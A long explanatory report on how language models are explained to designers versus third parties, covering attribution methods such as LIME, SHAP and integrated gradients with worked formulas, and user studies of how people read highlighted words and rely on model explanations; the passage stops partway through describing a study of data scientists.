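# Explaining a language model to third parties and understanding it as its designer

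## Two audiences for one language model

A language model is a computer program that reads and writes text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Two groups of people want to know why a model produces what it does, for different reasons. Its designers, meaning the people who build, train or study it, want to find out how it works inside so that they can repair or improve it. Third parties are people who did not build the model but have to rely on, judge or live with its output, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, an applicant whom a bank has turned down, a regulator, an auditor or a user with a question. Designers can examine and measure the inside of the model, while third parties usually have to interpret a display, which may be a chart, some coloured words or a few sentences of text.

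### What is inside the model

Before a model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the lists from the layer below to produce new ones. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

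Two kinds of number do the work. The weights are the model's settings. During training a program adjusts them, a little at a time and over an enormous quantity of text, so that the predictions improve; after training they stay put. The activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. In the simplest case a single activation is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are activations from the layer below, the w's are weights and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. Most current models are Transformers, a design from 2017 built around a mechanism called attention. For each position in the text, attention computes how much to draw on the other positions, as numbers between 0 and 1. These are the attention weights. The name is unlucky, because they change with every text and so behave like activations, whereas the trained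 weights do not change.

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. A language model is an unusual black box because its designers can print out every weight and activation, but the numbers come without labels. Nobody wrote them by hand, there are billions of them, and a single one rarely means anything by itself. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, attribute the opacity to the interactions between weights and activations, which obscure both the course of training and the behaviour of the finished model.

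A second obstacle for third parties is that companies keep the weights of many leading models private. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for studying a model need direct access to its weights and activations. Publishing the weights would let an outside researcher start work, but it would not help the bank's applicant.

### Pictures as a bridge

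Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, start from this difficulty. Such models, they write, are hard to interpret and hard to explain to third parties, and the bridge that designers often use is visualization. Their survey goes through dozens of pictures and tools, many of them for BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, and for its relatives. Some displays colour the words that mattered most to an output. Behind the colours lies an attribution, a score for each input word that measures how much the word contributed. Others draw attention weights as a heat map, or plot how activations rise and fall along a sentence. More recent displays show features. A feature in this sense is a direction in the model's activations, that is, a particular combination of them, that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. (Many papers also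 write "feature" for any input variable, such as a word or an applicant's income, and the phrase "feature attribution" comes from that older use.)

In their survey, Braşoveanu and Andonie compare seven systems that try to show a whole Transformer at once. All seven draw attention maps, but only two show the model's outputs, two show its training texts, and one offers an analysis of errors. Yet the survey describes outputs as "the core of explainability", arguing that people will not put a network into a commercial product if they cannot explain how it produced its outputs. Third parties ask about little besides outputs, so most of these tools address questions a designer would ask.

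Current visualizations may not serve the designer especially well either. Braşoveanu and Andonie remark that most seem to showcase methods and properties of neural networks that researchers already knew about. They would like displays that help people discover new properties, which would move visualization from communication towards research. This is an impression from reading the literature, and the survey does not support it with a count. The distinction is still useful, because a picture of something already established works well in a lecture or a sales meeting, but a designer looking for an unknown fault needs a picture that can show her something she didn't expect.

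### One pair of words, several meanings

Researchers disagree on how "interpretability" differs from "explainability." Calderon and Reichart (2024) report in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that much of the work in natural language processing treats the two as synonyms. Cynthia Rudin and Arrieta and colleagues, whose usage Calderon and Reichart summarize, instead call a model interpretable if it is transparent by construction and explainable if its explanation is produced afterwards. On this view, a decision tree that a loan officer can follow from top to bottom is interpretable, while a neural network with a second, simpler model fitted to imitate it is only explainable. A large language model would then not count as interpretable, however much its designers learned about its internal workings.

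A third camp divides the words by audience, but its members disagree about which word belongs to which audience. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, assigns explanation to technical staff and interpretation to end users. When a dashboard warning light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For a rejected rental applicant, the explanation would list the statistical model's coefficients and show that her total fell below the threshold, while the interpretation would be that she has no rental history and needs to establish one.

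In their discussion, Braşoveanu and Andonie assign the terms in nearly the same way. They place the question of which inputs matter most for a prediction under interpretability, and the question of what linguistic information the model encodes under explainability. They are not quite consistent, because a footnote elsewhere in the survey ties "explainable" to describing a prediction intuitively, through charts or tables, which fits the opposite assignment. They also observe that the choice of word depends on the speaker's profession. Designers of visualizations prefer "explainability", while machine learning researchers, statisticians and mathematicians prefer "interpretability".

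*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) describes interpretability as centred on the model and explainability as centred on people, but adds that there is no consensus yet on how they differ in practice. Ziems and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. For them, interpretability is about how a model operates in general, and explainability is about why it produced a specific output, in terms that a user can follow and contest. Practitioners lean this way too. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software. Ten tied explainability to a model's output or decision, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. But seven of the 15 called the terms interchangeable, so at least two people must have held both views.

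This report follows the usage of Ziems and colleagues and adds the audience to the definitions. Interpretability means understanding what happens inside the model. Explainability means giving a third party an account of the model's output that they can understand and use. Broniatowski's report uses the two labels the other way round, but the choice of labels doesn't affect the distinction.

### Finding something out and telling someone

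Calderon and Reichart's distinction between a method and an explanation holds whichever terms one uses. In their broad sense, an interpretability method is any approach that extracts an insight into a mechanism of the system. A mechanism is a process that links two states of the system, such as the raw text, the activations of the third layer, or the final output. The link between text and output is the whole model, while the link between the third layer's activations and the fourth's is a single layer. An explanation extracts the insight and also communicates it to a particular audience in terms that the audience understands, which involves choosing what to include.

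Calderon and Reichart's example is SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Computing the SHAP values is an interpretability method, while charting them and guiding the reader through the chart makes an explanation. That guidance is easy to leave out. Braşoveanu and Andonie complain about one of SHAP's own charts, which shows positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue but has no legend for its start and end values or for some of its markers, so people have to consult the documentation. By Calderon and Reichart's definition, such a chart is not an explanation for anyone who hasn't read the documentation.

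Whether an explanation is understandable depends on its audience. A designer can use a statement about neurons that a patient couldn't. Audiences also need explanations of different scope. A local account explains one output, and a global account explains the model's behaviour across many. Patients, customers and physicians who treat individual people need local accounts, while scientists and business planners mostly want global ones. Designers want local accounts when investigating one strange failure and global accounts when changing a component.

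Even a clearly communicated explanation may not be enough to base a decision on. Kaur and colleagues imagine a doctor whose diagnostic software shows a bar chart of the symptoms that most influenced its prediction for a patient. The chart may be correct and clear, but it doesn't show that the patient belongs to a group for which the model had little training data, or that the other symptoms are fluctuating.

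### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did, without being plausible, meaning convincing to a person, and vice versa. If a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode but the accompanying text cites her low income, the text is plausible but unfaithful. A graph that correctly traces the calculation with a thousand arrows is faithful but not plausible. Orgad and colleagues make the related point that understandability is orthogonal to faithfulness, so an accurate explanation may still be of no use to its reader.

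In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from other desirable properties of an interpretation. They also argued for judging faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic. Their argument is hard to reject for models of today's size. An account that fits on a page leaves out nearly all of a model's billions of operations, so it makes sense to ask how much of the model's behaviour the account gets right, and in which cases.

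For a designer, faithfulness comes first because she is going to change the model itself. If she has misidentified the part that causes an error, her repair won't fix it. She can also test an explanation by changing the model. For a model that sorts lists, Orgad and colleagues describe interfering with the component that supposedly compares two items, then checking whether those items change places in the output while unrelated behaviour stays intact. Calderon and Reichart go further and argue that ensuring faithfulness requires establishing causes. By their count, causal methods appear in only 5.2% of interpretability papers within NLP and 1.9% of those from other fields.

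A third party needs faithfulness just as much, and Calderon and Reichart warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead decision-makers and users into harmful decisions. But she cannot run the sorting test. She can judge an explanation only by whether it sounds true to her, so she is persuaded by plausibility. Kaur and colleagues expect that people who have been offered several plausible explanations will not look for the accurate one among them. They base this prediction on a theory of how people in organizations make sense of events, and did not test it in an experiment. Ziems and colleagues similarly warn that reasoning text, which a model writes before its final answer, may raise users' trust because it looks plausible, even where it misrepresents how the model reached the answer.

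Designers can misjudge models too. Kaur and colleagues cite studies in which machine learning practitioners, like ordinary users, misjudged models even when they had explanations, and access to the tools often led to too much trust. Designers have the advantage of being able to check their judgments, but this helps only when they do so.

### What researchers study, inside the field and outside it

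If the two audiences want different things, they should also do different things. Calderon and Reichart looked for such differences in the research literature. They retrieved 14,676 papers through the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, using queries such as "NLP interpretability". They then used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify each paper from its title and abstract, taking the majority vote of three answers. This identified 2,009 relevant papers, 1,495 from NLP and computer science and 514 from other fields, including medicine, psychology, neuroscience and the social sciences. They also used Gemini to label each paper by the kind of method and the mechanism it addressed.

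One of the two authors then labelled 100 papers by hand and found that 96% of those Gemini had marked relevant were relevant. The author's labels matched Gemini's on the kind of method in 92% of cases and on the mechanism in 93%. They matched on whether a method was local or global in 81% of cases, or 92% excluding the cases Gemini had marked "unknown".

Studies of how a model's internal components interact made up about five times as large a share of papers inside NLP as outside it. The paper concludes that people who do not develop models care less about their internals. Large language models (LLMs) widened the contrast in one respect. The figures below are percentages of the papers from 2023 and 2024, split by whether the paper used an LLM.

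| Kind of method | NLP, without LLM | NLP, with LLM | Other fields, without LLM | Other fields, with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, including attention | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| SHAP and the similar method LIME | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Natural-language explanation | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a model's internal components, such as neurons, layers and their connections, do. A natural-language explanation is text a model generates to justify its own prediction. This includes reasoning text and self-explanations, which describe why or how the model reached an answer. Among papers involving large language models, nearly half of those from other fields relied on natural-language explanations, compared with under a third of those in NLP. Calderon and Reichart find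 the rapid adoption concerning because researchers still dispute how reliable these explanations are. The concern has some force because the fields that rely most on this form of explanation, whose faithfulness is most in doubt, are furthest from the model's internals and so less able to check it.

The count supports the general picture better than it supports the conclusion about what people care about. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a research field is only a stand-in for an audience. The match is loose, because a psychiatrist who publishes on language models is a scientist with a dataset and has little in common with a patient. Outsiders also look inside a model when it serves their purpose. In neuroscience, which is an exception to the pattern, 64% of the papers used probing, which means training a small classifier to read some property out of a model's activations, or matching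 the activations against recordings of the brain.

Convenience could instead explain much of the gap. SHAP and LIME come as well-documented software packages that data scientists in every field already know, and anyone can get a textual explanation by typing a request. Calderon and Reichart write that many outsiders choose their methods for the wrong reason, because they are familiar and have good code. Access also matters, since a hospital team that uses a commercial chatbot cannot study its neurons. Some of the numbers are also small. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a total of 115 papers, of which three would be mechanistic. Calderon and Reichart identified papers with large language models by searching abstracts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Llama". They counted each year from June to June, so the data end in mid-2024, early in the spread of these models outside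 computer science.

### Why practitioners ask, and who acts on the answer

Interviews can reveal motives more directly than a count of abstracts. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people in nine countries. Five of the interviewees worked at universities, and most of the others were data scientists and engineers in companies. The researchers sorted the motives into explaining to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. Justification was the most common motive. Thirteen interviewees gave a reason of that kind, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations, and nine gave no other kind. A data scientist at a consultancy described clients in medicine who feared black-box models, and saw explanations as a way to "reassure the clients". Interviewees also mentioned debugging, for example in machine translation and legal work, but less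 often.

These interviewees are designers, and most of them build or study models, yet they chiefly want explanations they can give to somebody else. This complicates the division into two audiences with two kinds of tool, because the same engineer may use the same SHAP chart to look for a bug and to prepare for a client meeting. The interviewees' criteria for a useful explanation covered both uses, since they said it should be faithful and easy to understand.

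Existing methods seldom achieve this. All 15 interviewees had used SHAP, LIME or both, and 11 found the methods they used insufficient for their goals. Some said that explanations they understood were unclear to project partners or clients. Conversely, one NLP engineer lacked the medical knowledge to follow explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts. Several said that their usual methods become infeasible for large language models because of the models' size. Fifteen people are too few to represent a profession, and only 14 of the 94 experts the team first approached were interested in taking part, so the proportions deserve less weight than the complaints themselves. One remedy the interviewees proposed was to tailor explanations to each group of users.

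Orgad and colleagues make that idea more precise in a position paper. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by what it enables people to do, and they list five audiences, each with an action and a suitable output.

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
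| Engineers who deploy a model | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Check the reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A broad rationale in human terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

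The first row describes designers and the last three describe third parties. Deployment engineers fall between the two, since they may have built the application but only rented the model, and how much of its internals they can see depends on the supplier. Third parties also differ in what they need. A clinician has to decide about one patient and an auditor about a whole system, so an explanation that helps the clinician may be useless to the auditor.

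The list also relies on findings from one row being usable in another, and Orgad and colleagues regard this transfer as the bottleneck. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant signs, and highlighted pixels do not show this. Similarly, a report that layers 7 and 9 interact gives developers little help in fixing a fault. Users can also inform developers, since a clinician who notices that the explanations are unreliable may have found a failure that the engineers missed.

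## Coloured words shown to lay readers

A person who wants to know why a language model classed her restaurant review as negative may get the review back with some of its words coloured, with darker colours for the words that counted more. The colour represents the word's attribution, a score that software can calculate in several ways. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this display an intuitive way to communicate a model's behaviour to users. Most of the research behind it concerns classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative", but researchers have since adapted the methods to models that write answers.

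### How a word gets its score

Let x be the text, x₁ to xₙ its words, and f(x) the probability that the model gives to the output in question, for instance "positive". The most direct method deletes a word and runs the model again:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores +0.3. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the text has become odd, even if the missing word didn't matter.

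Anyone with access to the inside of the model can avoid deleting words by using gradients. The gradient gives a slope for each of the numbers that stand for a word, which is the rate at which the probability would change if that number grew slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the products:

score of word i = (∂f/∂xᵢ₁)·xᵢ₁ + (∂f/∂xᵢ₂)·xᵢ₂ + …

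This takes one run forwards through the model and one backwards. It can fail badly where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that equals its single input as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the score is also zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

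Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline b, such as a text whose numbers are all zero. It moves from there to the real text in m small steps and averages the slopes along the way:

score of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at b + (k/m)(x − b) for k = 1, …, m

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the model.

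LIME does not need the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the text with random words missing and record the model's output for each. They describe a copy by a list z, in which zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it has gone. Then they fit a much simpler model to the results:

g(z) = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₙzₙ

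The coefficients c are the scores. LIME fits them by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², the weighted squared error over all the copies. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so copies with few words removed count most. The parameter σ sets how fast the weight shrinks. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the display short. Researchers call g a local surrogate because it approximates the large model only near this one text.

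Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, the calculation starts with no words, adds them one at a time in some order, and notes how much the probability changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with word i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not contain word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words of S come before word i. A text of 20 words has 2²⁰ partial texts, just over a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

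Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. They proved that, among all methods whose scores add up to an approximation of the output, including LIME, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output exactly, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. LIME with its usual weights breaks the first condition, the third or both, but a different choice of weights turns its coefficients into Shapley values.

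The person who runs the software must still decide what the model receives when a word is "missing". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof holds only once this is fixed, and that the choice affects the scores. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the usual starting point is the model's average output or its output for a baseline, such as an empty text in sentiment classification. Even with the same baseline, two methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output that equals the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the change entirely to the input of 1, while the Shapley method credits half to each input. The researchers find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

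### What one colour per word hides

Take the two-word review "not bad". Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". If "not" arrives first, it changes the probability by −0.1, and "bad" then changes it by +0.3. If "bad" arrives first, it contributes −0.4 and "not" then adds +0.6. The Shapley values are the averages:

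"not": (−0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = +0.25

"bad": (+0.3 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.05

They add up to 0.2, the difference between the review's 0.7 and the empty text's 0.5, so the accounts balance. On the screen, "not" would have a clear positive colour and "bad" would be almost white. A reader would reasonably conclude that "not" is a favourable word for this model and that "bad" hardly matters. Yet "not" on its own lowers the probability slightly, and "bad" on its own lowers it a great deal. The review comes out positive because of the combination, and the size of that effect is

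0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = +0.7.

The interaction between "not" and "bad" is the change in the effect of "bad", from −0.4 to +0.3, when "not" is also present. The Shapley calculation adds half of this interaction to each word's separate effect, so a display with one colour per word can't show the interaction on its own.

A designer would want to see the +0.7 interaction. It suggests that the model has learned something about negation, which she can check by trying "not good" and "not terrible". If the interaction were zero, the separate effects would give "not bad" a probability of 0, and she could expect errors on other negated reviews. She cannot distinguish these cases using only the two Shapley values, because very different sets of four probabilities can produce the same pair of values.

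The other methods would colour the same review differently. The gradient methods need each word to take values between "absent" and "present", and the simplest formula that fits all four probabilities is 0.5 − 0.1s − 0.4t + 0.7st, where s is the amount of "not" and t the amount of "bad", each between 0 and 1. For LIME, suppose the full review has a weight of 1, each one-word copy ½ and the empty copy ¼.

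| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the word out | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Gradient times input | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| LIME, with the weights above | +0.37 | +0.07 |
| Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.05 |

Depending on the method, "bad" counts clearly in favour of "positive", slightly in favour or slightly against, and all five results are correct. Leaving a word out measures its effect given the rest of the text, whereas a Shapley value averages its effects over all the partial texts. A designer can look up which method she is using, but a lay reader sees only the colour, and whoever supplies the display could pick the method whose colours look best. Deliberate deception is also possible. Braşoveanu and Andonie note that attacks can easily fool both SHAP and LIME, and they mention credit rating as a task where somebody might deploy a biased model.

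Bastings and Filippova accept that scores for single words are an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They defend such scores as a way to find which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and for that purpose prefer them to attention weights, which reflect only one point in the computation. They also observe that papers often don't say who the intended user is, but that it is typically a model developer.

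Researchers have also tried displays that keep the interactions between words. Sun describes methods that score pairs of words, and others that score pairs of longer phrases. In a fact-checking example, single-word highlights might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but they cannot show that "Rodney" in the claim corresponds to "Rodney" in the evidence, as pair scores can. However, a text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs. A designer can sort the scores by size and inspect the largest, but a customer could not read a paragraph with every pair coloured in.

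### What readers take from the colours

People can misread a score shown as a colour even when the score is correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colours as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from English online reviews, with every word on a red background of varying intensity. They told the participants that a model was judging the sentiment of the sentences. Participants rated how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"), which produced 7,500 ratings.

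The researchers drew the scores behind the colours at random for each participant instead of computing them from a model, so an error in an attribution method could not distort the results. If people simply read off the colour, it should be the only property of the word that affects their ratings. To check this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated a separate curve for each possible influence, such as the word's length or position, and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others.

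Colour had by far the strongest effect, so participants understood the display roughly as its makers intended. But several other factors shifted the ratings. Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the effect declined. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Participants rated strongly positive or negative words, the kind a reader would pick out when judging a review, as more important than neutral words of the same colour. Ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked among those in its sentence, and they rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

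The team repeated the experiment in German with a supposed fact-checking model, and 25 participants from Germany, Austria and Switzerland gave 3,750 ratings. A third study returned to English reviews, with 9,000 ratings from 60 new participants, and replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on how people read the coloured text.

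| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Place in the series of 150 | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the colour in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
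| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Word length is the only irrelevant factor that influenced the ratings in all three studies. Schuff and colleagues suspect a visual cause, because the software coloured a box around each word, so longer words had larger coloured areas. The German results for capitals and grammar also look plausible. German capitalizes all its nouns, and participants gave high ratings to time expressions and numbers, and the truth of a claim often depends on these.

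Participants' comments help explain some of the other effects. Several compared the colours within a sentence and had no fixed idea of how dark the red could get. This would explain the effect of rank and perhaps that of sentence length, since a long sentence has a wider range of colours to compare. Others mixed in their own opinions. One participant noted that a full stop was red but gave it only a 3, because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Psychologists use the term attribute substitution for answering an easier question in place of a difficult one. Here, participants were asked what mattered to the model and instead answered what would matter to them. Very pale colours had a separate effect. One participant saw hardly any colour on a surname and decided that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

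A designer hopes to find unexpected dependencies, such as a classifier's reliance on punctuation. If a classifier had this fault, a coloured full stop would be evidence of it, and a reader who discounted the colour because punctuation shouldn't matter would miss the fault.

One possible objection is that random colours make no sense, so people rely on their own opinions instead. The effect of positive and negative meaning disappeared in the third study, which is consistent with this. But that study split its ratings among three displays, leaving only 3,000 for the plain coloured text, so it was also less likely to detect a small effect. All three studies show that irrelevant factors shift the ratings, but they don't show whether the shifts are large enough to change what anybody does.

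The colour of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings of 150 Wikipedia sentences, with random scores for 64 participants and SHAP values from a real model for another 36. With random scores, a word of medium colour seemed more important when it formed a phrase with a darker word to its left, as "York" does with "New". If the two words did not belong to the same phrase, a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right instead, so the evidence that neighbours matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern. The study also reproduced the effect of word length with both kinds of score.

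Jacovi and colleagues call their result a proof of existence, valid for one common kind of display and for lay readers of English. They question whether software should keep showing importance word by word. The "not bad" example gives a mathematical reason for the same doubt. Each word is scored separately, but readers combine words into phrases, and not necessarily as the model does.

### Bar charts, corrected colours and force plots

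In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried to fix the display. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a small bar for each word. All bars had the same width regardless of word length, and a fixed top and bottom marked the highest and lowest possible scores.

The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that coloured area had caused it. The drift over the course of the experiment and the effect of rank both remained. The remaining rank effect surprised the researchers, because fixed end points should have made it unnecessary to compare one word with the next.

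For the corrected colours, the team used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important each word would seem. Software then adjusted the colours in small, repeated steps, weakening those of words that people were predicted to overrate and strengthening those of words they were predicted to underrate. By the model's estimate, this removed 94.9% of the bias in "Great people!" and all of it in "Horrible service." In tests with real readers, the correction did flatten the drift over time, but it replaced the old effect of word length with a different and equally distorting one, and it raised the ratings of pale words. Neither repair helped with most of the other factors.

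Colour correction also creates a conflict between the two audiences. It changes the colour that a word's calculated score would give it, so that lay readers perceive the score correctly. A designer who compares the corrected colours across words, or copies them into an analysis, would be working with altered data. The bars don't alter the scores, so they seem the better choice for both groups where space allows.

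Moving the scores out of the text and into a chart doesn't always make them easier to read. SHAP's force plot lays the scores end to end along a line. For "not bad" it would start at 0.5, move up by 0.25 in red for "not", and move back by 0.05 in blue for "bad", ending at 0.7. Braşoveanu and Andonie criticize this plot for its missing legend. They think it should in theory be easy to read and that a visualization should be self-explanatory, and they find SHAP's summary plots easier.

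The chart does not explain its starting value, for example, which Lundberg and Lee define as the output one would predict without knowing any of the inputs. A designer knows that somebody chose this reference point and that another choice would change every block in the chart. A customer could easily mistake the 0.5 for a verdict the model reached before it read her review.

### Whether highlights improve decisions

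A display that people misread a little might still help them decide, as early experiments seemed to show. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly, and people who had a model's prediction and explanation judged 74.6% correctly. But the model alone scored 87.0%, so people would have done better to accept every prediction without looking at the explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected such cases in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found the same pattern in every study for which they could compare the figures.

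They therefore designed a fairer test, in which people and model were about equally accurate and each got right some cases the other got wrong. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative and earned a bonus for correct answers. To help them, they had a classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with an accuracy of 84%. One group saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Another also saw the words LIME had marked as most influential. Each group had about 100 people.

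People without help were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the classifier's prediction and confidence reached 89%, better than either people or the classifier alone. Those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Results were similar for book reviews and for questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), for which the researchers used short written explanations instead of highlights.

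The averages hide two effects that roughly cancel out. Explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right, because they accepted its advice more often. When the model was wrong, the same readiness to agree made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. On the book reviews, accuracy when the model was wrong rose by 5%, possibly because its mistakes there were obvious and made people wary.

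Bansal and colleagues tested two improvements. The first showed the words supporting the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People became less inclined to follow doubtful advice, but not significantly more accurate. The second replaced LIME's words with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand as the most convincing evidence for each answer. Participants rated these explanations more highly but did no better. So, at least in this task, better-looking highlights would not have solved the problem, and a more accurate attribution method probably wouldn't have either.

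More recent studies, most of them using large language models, have tried to supplement or replace the colours. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) showed people words that a model used to detect fake reviews. Such words are linked to deception in the data, but the link is hard to guess. Participants who could not work out a reason either ignored the highlights or made up explanations unrelated to the model's behaviour. The researchers then added descriptions of broader language patterns that a language model had proposed from those words. Participants examined the descriptions critically and became more selective about when to follow the model. However, the descriptions are conjectures, so they may help a reader judge a review without being a faithful account of the classifier.

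In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also concerns fake reviews, the great majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few valued it as a quick aid. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", and several others suggested combining a written explanation with fewer coloured words.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that written explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether or not those were correct, just as highlights had done for the beer reviews. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on incorrect answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions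 from census and student data. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy, but they followed the model's predictions more often when these came with a neutral explanation than when they came with none.

The most encouraging results come from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which again used LSAT questions. Participants who read explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction, 47.0% for those who saw the model's probabilities and 55.5% for those who read explanations by experts. They agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers. They corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers (47.5%), though this was more than any other group did.

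Readers can check the argument in an LSAT explanation or open a source link to find out whether an answer is right, without knowing anything about the model. To check an answer using coloured words, they would have to know which words the model should have relied on, and in the fake-review task people did not know this. However, the explanations and links do not show how the model arrived at its answer. The explanations in the 2025 study gave reasons why an answer was correct, which were not necessarily the reasons why the model had produced it.

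### When the reader is a data scientist

Highlights have more clearly helped people who can act on them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the test messages they had held back, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME showed that some predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The researchers could then look at the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection and would have failed elsewhere. A lay reader who saw "Posting" in colour would have been in the same position as the people who saw "Chicago", whereas a designer can count the messages, change the training data and run the classifier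 again.

But designers do not always make such checks. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a second tool that directly plots the parts of a simpler kind of model. The task was to use tables of US census data, not text, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults like those data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to the average age, 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Every participant had a tutorial on the tool.

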